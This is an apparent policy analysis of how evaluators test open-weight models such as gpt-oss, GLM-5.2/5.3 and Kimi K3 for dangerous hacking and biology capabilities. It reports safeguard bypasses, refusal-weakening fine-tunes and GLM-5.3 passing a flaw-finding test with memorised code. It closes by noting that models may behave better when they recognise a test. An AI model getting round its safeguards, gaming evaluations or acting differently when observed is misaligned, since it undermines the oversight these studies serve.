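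OpenAI's study already did some of this. It specified the adversary's skills, infrastructure and rough budget, but not a time limit. Its negative finding can be read as a claim that a skilled group with a few million dollars of computing, using the methods of mid-2025, would not get gpt-oss to High. Anyone with similar resources could try to disprove that. They would not need to know about OpenAI's filters, which the company could change at any time if gpt-oss were a closed model.

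The narrower claim does not cover a government that spends far more than the assumed budget, and it weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of the same training run halved every year, a run that cost $4 million in 2025 would cost $1 million in 2027. The budget should reflect the most capable group likely to publish a dangerous version, not the typical person who downloads the model, because one group can share its work with everyone.

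Still, a stated adversary and budget let readers see which attacks a negative finding covers and argue about whether the list is long enough.

There are still few published examples of worst-case fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly describes the field in 2025, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. By mid-2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed pre-release testing for deliberate harmful retraining as a priority, and Tse and colleagues call it necessary. These recommendations are not fully independent, because Casper and Galeev were both lead writers of the Singapore document, although that document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

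Developers' reports still feature refusal rates prominently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model, says in its summary that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. The report also covers tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and outside firms tested the model before release. But the 88.9 percent figure applies to Beam as released, so it doesn't show what somebody could make the model do after retraining it.

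## What outside evaluators have done with open-weight models

Outside evaluators have mostly tested open-weight models as released, with the developer's recommended settings and a fixed budget. They have rarely retrained the models or removed their refusals, though anyone with the weights can do both. Much of this work has been published by two government institutes, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Their headline result is usually an estimate of how many months an open-weight model lags behind the best closed ones. In their assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they did not say whether any of them had reached a capability threshold.

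### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on cloud processors under its own control, so DeepSeek could not see or block the questions, or change the model partway through. To make sure a faulty set-up wasn't lowering the model's scores, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

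That check was worth doing, but it covers only part of the testing. GPQA-Diamond asks for one answer per question. In the hacking and software tests, the model works through many steps with tools, and the software around it matters much more. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

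CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics, scoring 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond to GPT-5.5's 96 percent. It was far behind on a set of hacking challenges, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 percent, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the samples.

To combine the results, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and

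probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. Fitting this relationship to all the results puts every model on one scale, even if some models didn't take every test. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

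CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and because two of the nine were not public, which makes it less likely that the model had trained on the answers. But the eight-month gap is an average over five equally weighted fields, and only one of the nine benchmarks tested hacking. The model's 32 percent score on that benchmark is more useful for judging whether it has reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, though CAISI did not say what score would be dangerous.

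### GLM-5.2 and the effort AISI did not make

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The comparison covers 70 narrow hacking tasks and several simulated networks. The main network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

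| Model | Closest match on the narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That estimate is somewhat favorable to V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled partway through lacked a hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long task.

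AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it did not pursue elicitation specific to them. It does not explain why it considers the underestimate slight. A fixed token budget could penalise a model that writes more at each step. A check on the narrow tasks partly addresses this concern. The same closed models remained the closest matches when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI reported no similar check for The Last Ones, where every run stopped at 100 million tokens.

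CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without a short prompt from Z.ai that told it how to lay out its answers. The prompt didn't make the model better at mathematics, so the lower scores would have understated its ability.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and finished its report on 8 July, about three weeks after the release. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on its narrow tasks. The security company Irregular reached roughly the same result in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which put the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and two other closed models. The agreement between three evaluators with different tests is more reassuring about the ranking than about the model's maximum ability,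 because all three could have missed the same untapped ability.

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when the request doesn't sound malicious. Refusals are therefore unlikely to have lowered the exploit scores much.

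The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it had no full run of the hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 to support that comparison for hacking.

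### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and called the results preliminary.

Their main benchmark was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It awards partial credit for each stage of an attack. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

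| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) reported the 76 percent figure in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and noted that the institutes did not name the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported GLM-5.2's result on code execution.

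Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. One success is enough to show that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

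The institutes had turned off the system-level safeguards on the American models, presumably with the developers' cooperation, so they could run a broader set of tests on those closed models than on Kimi K3, whose weights were about to be released. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap between it and the American models is probably real, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Kimi K3's overall position on CAISI's hacking scale was based on ExploitBench alone, and the institutes gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

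Kimi K3's weights have since been released. AISI had said it would then test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2, but neither institute appears to have published a repeat assessment. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, still describes its results as preliminary.

A repeat could test a possible explanation for the low scores. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of a Claude model, though this remains unproven. The Decoder suggests that, if the accusation is true, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. A generally strong model that has seen little hacking material might improve quickly at hacking with some extra training, and an evaluator with the weights could test whether Kimi K3 does.

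### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's test

Outside evaluators put more time and effort into testing Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. At least four outside organisations then tested the model's hacking ability.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

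Anthropic went further than the others. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered version could still do most of its normal tasks.

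On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. Mythos Preview appeared in April, about four months before GLM-5.3, so this result fits CAISI's estimate of the lag.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own best hacking models, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. Others can check its results because the weights are public. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute used their own tests, and each found either a marked improvement or a record for an open-weight model.

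Weakening refusals is still a long way from worst-case fine-tuning, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss remains the fullest published example of that.

Irregular's testing also suggests that positive findings can overstate a model's capabilities. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none of the challenges in the same suite. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. In some of those runs, the remembered code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found, but the score probably still overstates how well it would find flaws in software it had never seen. Irregular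 has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so evaluators need to watch for it whatever kind of access they have.

### A lag is not a threshold

Open-weight models can cross a capability threshold even if their lag behind closed models never shrinks, because the threshold is a fixed level of ability. Suppose a threshold is 1,000 points on CAISI's scale. The best closed model scores 1,200, and the best open-weight model, eight months behind, scores 800. A year later they score 1,800 and 1,400. The lag is still eight months, but the best open-weight model is now above the threshold.

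A lag can support a claim about a threshold if somebody has already judged the older model against that threshold. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can't, because they don't know which American models it used. Even when the models are named, they have to match on the ability that the threshold concerns. GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks but falls behind it in a long attack, and a threshold may depend on either ability.

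Defenders can still use AISI's measurement of the lag to estimate roughly how long they have before the abilities of today's best closed models become available without the same safeguards. The figure is less useful for comparing what misusers can get now, because the institutes tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face. An open-weight model that is four months behind but does not refuse may be more useful to a misuser than the best closed model with those safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI likewise told TechCrunch that the most capable models are not the same as the riskiest ones.

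The conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network comes closer to supporting a threshold claim, because it describes what the model can do without comparing it to another model. Someone would still have to decide whether this ability is enough to require extra safeguards. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outside evaluators had no developer-set threshold to test that model against.

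In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) judged models against its own thresholds, which evaluators rarely do. It sorted open-weight and closed models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow means that a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that a stronger claim would need more detailed work. The models are now out of date. But a finding that a risk cannot be ruled out is often the most that a negative result can support, and it gives a government or developer more to act on than a figure in months.

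### Very little on biology

Most of these tests concern hacking. AISI warns that its lag estimate does not cover other abilities. CAISI's science benchmarks include some biology, but they measure general knowledge, and the best models all score around 90 percent or more on GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model that confidently described a procedure that would never work could therefore look worse on this test than one that gave a brief, correct answer. The result is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help a novice, which is the criterion for OpenAI's High threshold.

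SaferAI's biology tasks are an exception, and they again showed a lag, with GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models. Governments may also have done more testing than they have published. AISI didn't reveal the results of its 2025 tests of open-weight models until July 2026, and it would have stronger reasons to withhold biology results.

### Is CAISI neutral?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has used CAISI's findings to argue that the United States leads in AI. CAISI's reports often cover more than safety. For example, CAISI measured how heavily Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, censors its answers in Chinese and how often people had downloaded it.

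A biased evaluator could make a foreign model look weak by making little effort to elicit its abilities. Fixing the benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did, doesn't prevent this, and reproducing a GPQA-Diamond score only partly guards against it. However, some of CAISI's findings are favourable to Chinese developers. It reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability also agrees with those of a British institute and a private company.

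Small differences in score also call for caution because the same model's score can vary between assessments. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment two weeks later scored it at 24 percent and did not explain the change. A difference of about three points is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

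### Why evaluators do less than the weights allow

None of the four government assessments described in detail above involved changing a model's weights.

| Assessment | How the evaluator ran the model | Effort to raise the score | Changed the weights? | Judged a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Own cloud servers | Developer's recommended settings | No | No |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Own cloud servers | Recommended settings and Z.ai's prompt for mathematics | No | No |
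| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Without using the developers' own services | None specific to the models; repeated some refused tasks | No | No |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Before the weights were out | None reported | No | No |

The cost of running the models doesn't explain this. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI ran each model ten times. A hundred attempts with V4 Pro would have cost about $120 and would have been far more likely than ten to reveal an attack that works only occasionally.

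Retraining a model takes much more memory than running it, and the models have grown. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, the combined memory of 35 processors that could each run gpt-oss-120b by themselves. Retraining every weight in the ordinary way takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45,000 gigabytes and 560 such processors. Some methods use less memory by adjusting only a small part of a model, but the evaluator still has to hold the rest in memory. An academic group that could have retrained gpt-oss may be unable to retrain Kimi K3.

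The work also takes skills that running a benchmark doesn't. An evaluator without the resources that OpenAI had for gpt-oss could spend a large sum on a failed training run and learn almost nothing from it.

In biology, the evaluator would also need dangerous material to train the model on and experts to judge the results. If the retraining worked, the evaluator would have to guard a dangerous model and could publish only part of its report. A government institute can meet these demands more easily than a university or a small nonprofit can, which is another reason why the public record contains so little about biology.

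Evaluators also choose to work quickly, even though they face no deadline with open weights. CAISI and AISI reported on Kimi K3 one week after its release. Officials and defenders want an answer while a model is new, and a five-month study of GLM-5.2 would have appeared after GLM-5.3 replaced it. But a threshold claim about open weights has to hold for years, and a slower study would support such a claim better than another early estimate of the lag.

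Moonshot has since made a claim that such a study could test. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures. No outsider had verified either score. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could try to add the missing training back, so an evaluator with the weights would need to find out how much of the 9.5-point gap this closes and how much it costs.

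## Whether others can repeat and check the result

Readers of an evaluation of a closed model mostly have to trust whoever ran it. If the weights are public, a reader who doubts the result can download them and run the test again, without asking the evaluator or the developer. This is probably the strongest reason to think open release makes threshold claims more credible. A careless or biased evaluator would have to expect that somebody could expose the error, even years later.

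### The argument for a fixed copy

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a "versioning problem" for scientific research in general: a finding about a closed model reliably applies only to the runs in the study, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. For example, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 part of that study, because neither version is still available. A downloaded model avoids this problem because it is "fixed by definition".

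Outsiders can't separate a closed model's own behaviour from the effects of the software around it, a difficulty that has been called a "credit assignment problem". Anyone with the weights can avoid this by running the model alone.

Michaelov and colleagues think some claims can be supported without open weights. A closed model is enough for an "existence proof", which shows that something is possible. To measure or compare closed models, researchers would need the provider to let them choose an exact version, keep that version available and give trustworthy assurances about both. They knew of no provider that did this. Their distinction roughly matches the one between positive and negative findings. If a model once gave dangerous help, a good record of that remains evidence after the model is gone. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends much more on people being able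 to test it again with better methods.

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tests only open-weight models because their weights will not change after the study.

A developer can replace or remove the files on a model's download page, so Michaelov and colleagues advise recording the date and source and, where possible, keeping a copy. Evaluators can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. If two evaluators get the same checksum, they almost certainly have the same weights.

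Outsiders can also repeat tests on closed models while those models are still available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran GPQA, the graduate-level science exam, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' reported scores were close to Epoch AI's. CAISI did a similar check when it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the same exam. Open weights therefore matter most for old models and for tests that a provider would block.

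### Same weights, different scores

Two people who run identical weights can still get different scores. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change an answer. At one point in a response, the model's two most likely next words were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent, while in another, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The model picked a different word each time, and everything it wrote afterwards could differ too.

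Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and how many questions the model handled at once. The models always chose the most likely next word, which in theory should have produced identical answers on every set-up. One reasoning model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic, the variation disappeared on AIME and almost disappeared on the larger test.

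Software can have a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 78.5 percent with the reference software and 61.9 percent with an engine called Ollama. Among the other engines, its best and worst scores were about 5 points apart. A larger model's scores on the same test varied by less than 0.1 points across all the engines, so these gaps can't be used as a margin of error for every model. Some of the gaps came from default settings that an evaluator could correct.

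*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with Ollama. In its experiments, Ollama used a converted copy of the weights from Ollama's own collection, so the file differed from the one the other engines used. A checksum would reveal this.

The choice of engine also changed one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points, which matters for safeguard testing. Yet Pape and colleagues analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that they rarely reported the software used to run their models. The team's experiments used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a model as large as Kimi K3 is uncertain.

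Many evaluators can't run a model that large themselves, so they rent access from a hosting company, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a closed model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b and found combined quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6. The six versions that ran at lower numerical precision averaged 5.5 points below the reference group on a mathematics test. The exact figures warrant some caution because the paper gives the largest gap on another mathematics test as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. But Epoch AI found the same general problem when it compared GLM-4.6 across 15 providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the choice of provider caused the widest swings in Epoch AI's results.

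Developers don't always explain how to run their models well. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison complained that open-weight models tend to arrive as weights "plus loose instructions" for a single platform. Running a model incorrectly can matter more than rounding. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and according to OpenAI's model card it scored 50.4 percent on AIME 2025 at the low setting and 92.5 percent at the high one. Someone who tested it at the low setting and compared the result with the high-setting score could wrongly accuse OpenAI of inflating its score by 42 points.

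A score is only a lower bound on ability, so a second evaluator's lower score may just reflect a poorer set-up. A much higher score would undermine the first evaluator's negative finding. Small differences are hard to interpret. For example, the retrained gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests, but a change of software can produce a gap that large. With open weights, the evaluators can at least exchange software and settings and find out why they disagree.

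### Private tests and what evaluators can disclose

Someone who wants to repeat a test also needs the questions. Evaluators often keep tests of dangerous abilities private, partly because the questions and answers could help someone do harm. They also worry about contamination, where the model has seen the test in training. Secrecy can therefore make the first result more trustworthy but harder for others to check.

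Anyone can download gpt-oss, but repeating OpenAI's tests of it exactly would require more than the model.

| OpenAI's test | Source of the questions | What someone repeating it would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific | The version of o1-preview without safety measures that marked the answers |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Written with Gryphon Scientific and never published | The questions |
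| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about laboratory procedures that are not online | The questions |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset, which OpenAI made open-ended | OpenAI's changes and its list of blocked websites |
| Professional hacking challenges | Public competitions | OpenAI's selection and its list of blocked websites |

An outsider could write new questions that test the same skills. If gpt-oss also did badly on those, that would support OpenAI's negative finding. If it did well, OpenAI could reply that the new questions were easier, and outsiders would struggle to check that without access to both sets.

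Keeping questions private can also distort comparisons between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that evaluators may protect their questions by running Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to keep any data. If those hosts run the models badly, the gap between open and closed models looks larger than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by running the weights on their own machines.

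Evaluators who can't publish a test can still explain it. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with feedback from 23 outside experts, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and details of any human comparison. They also call for a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out.

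Under the standard, a report should state which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the evaluator chose them before running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60 percent is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it and calls for more testing. The report should also say what evidence would prove its overall conclusion wrong.

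If some details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body too, but they no longer depend on the developer alone. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow others to repeat every result, because the model, the software around it or the test may be private. A report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are poor, because STREAM covers only the reporting.

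*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three closed models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The reports came out before STREAM did, and all three authors had helped to write the standard, so this was not an independent test of its usefulness.

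The details of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, using a version in which the model chose a single answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. Anyone relying on OpenAI's version would have missed the improvement. SecureBio was able to find it, although both models were closed, because it had the harder test and could still use both models.

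### Has anyone repeated OpenAI's retraining?

OpenAI's negative finding from its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an obvious result to check, since the weights have been public since August 2025. No research paper posted since then appears to report an outside repetition, though somebody may have tried one privately or described it elsewhere. The apparent lack of a paper doesn't show that the finding is wrong or that nobody could test it.

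Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat Wallace and colleagues' work exactly, because it relied on internal data and software. The researchers also published only a high-level description of it, to avoid helping attackers.

Another group could refute the finding by getting gpt-oss to High by any method within the budget OpenAI assumed. A failed attempt would also be informative, but only if the group was sufficiently skilled.

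OpenAI said it had asked outside experts to review its methods "rather than repeat similar work", because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. That explanation is reasonable, but the main evidence that releasing the model was safe still came from the company that wanted to release it.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang were the three outside reviewers, and METR published an account of its work in October 2025. METR called its scope "intentionally narrow". It could recommend better elicitation or additional tests only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

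OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers also questioned the researchers for an hour. This gave METR information that nobody could get from the weights alone, but it was reviewing plans and early results. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' recommendations.

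METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran every model | Implemented |
| Train on biology material closer to ProtocolQA | Added procedures with deliberate mistakes | Implemented |
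| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computation | Provided this for one test | Implemented |
| Explain the assumed attacker's resources | Described them in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

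The review clearly improved the evidence. An inflated ProtocolQA score could have made a model look more dangerous than it was, and outsiders would have had trouble spotting the error. However, METR was fairly generous in counting the third recommendation, which was to provide results in both fields, as implemented.

METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, and METR doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's model card combines the figures for all three reviewers and says the company acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

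METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove one reference. While discussing the criteria for High, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential. Readers can therefore tell that the two versions differ, but not how. Anthropic's newer publication rules for METR would let METR say publicly whether it agreed with such a removal.

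### The undisclosed line for "High"

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, the most important one for anyone checking a threshold claim. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers possible threats and the available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

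OpenAI did publish several human scores for comparison. They show how much depends on the choice of line.

| Biology test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Experts, roughly 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Human average, 40% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert, 63% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Experts' consensus answers, 80% | Below |
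| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Median expert, 42% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | Below |

Two outsiders could agree on every score the retrained gpt-oss gets and still disagree about whether it is High. Suppose a model counts as High if it beats the human score on most of the five tests. With a human score of 63 percent on Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss passes three tests and is High. With a human score of 80 percent, it passes only two and is not High. If a model has to pass all five tests, gpt-oss is not High with either human score.

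METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, which could be decisive because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests that METR considered. The reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment but did not say whether a model has to pass it to be rated High.

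If a developer makes the final decision by overall judgement instead of a fixed formula, outsiders can't work out from the scores what it should have decided, or tell whether it changed its standard after seeing the results. Still, developers have good reasons not to rely on a fixed formula. A test can turn out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did, and a developer that knows the exact passing score might train its model to stay just below it. Experts can also notice a danger that none of the tests measures.

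Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can measure how often it finds mistakes in laboratory procedures, and others can check that measurement. They can compare the result with a threshold of their own, or point out that gpt-oss scores below the median expert on ProtocolQA. But even with open weights, they can't show which side of OpenAI's threshold the model is on without knowing where that threshold is. OpenAI has published indicative scores for some newer models, such as GPT-Rosalind-6, but its leaders still make the final decision.

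METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them unchanged between models. It recognises that this is difficult when developers add new tests, so it suggests a compromise: developers would update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. If the thresholds were public, anyone with the weights could check a developer's classification as well as its scores.

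## Giving evaluators weight-level tests without public release

Retraining a model and reading its internal states both require access to its weights, but the evaluator doesn't need to have a copy. A developer could keep the weights on its own machines and let outsiders run these tests there. If developers of closed models did this routinely, open release would lose much of its advantage as a source of evidence about capability thresholds.

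### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators increasingly want deeper access as models get better at detecting when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that a model may behave better in a test it detects than in real use.

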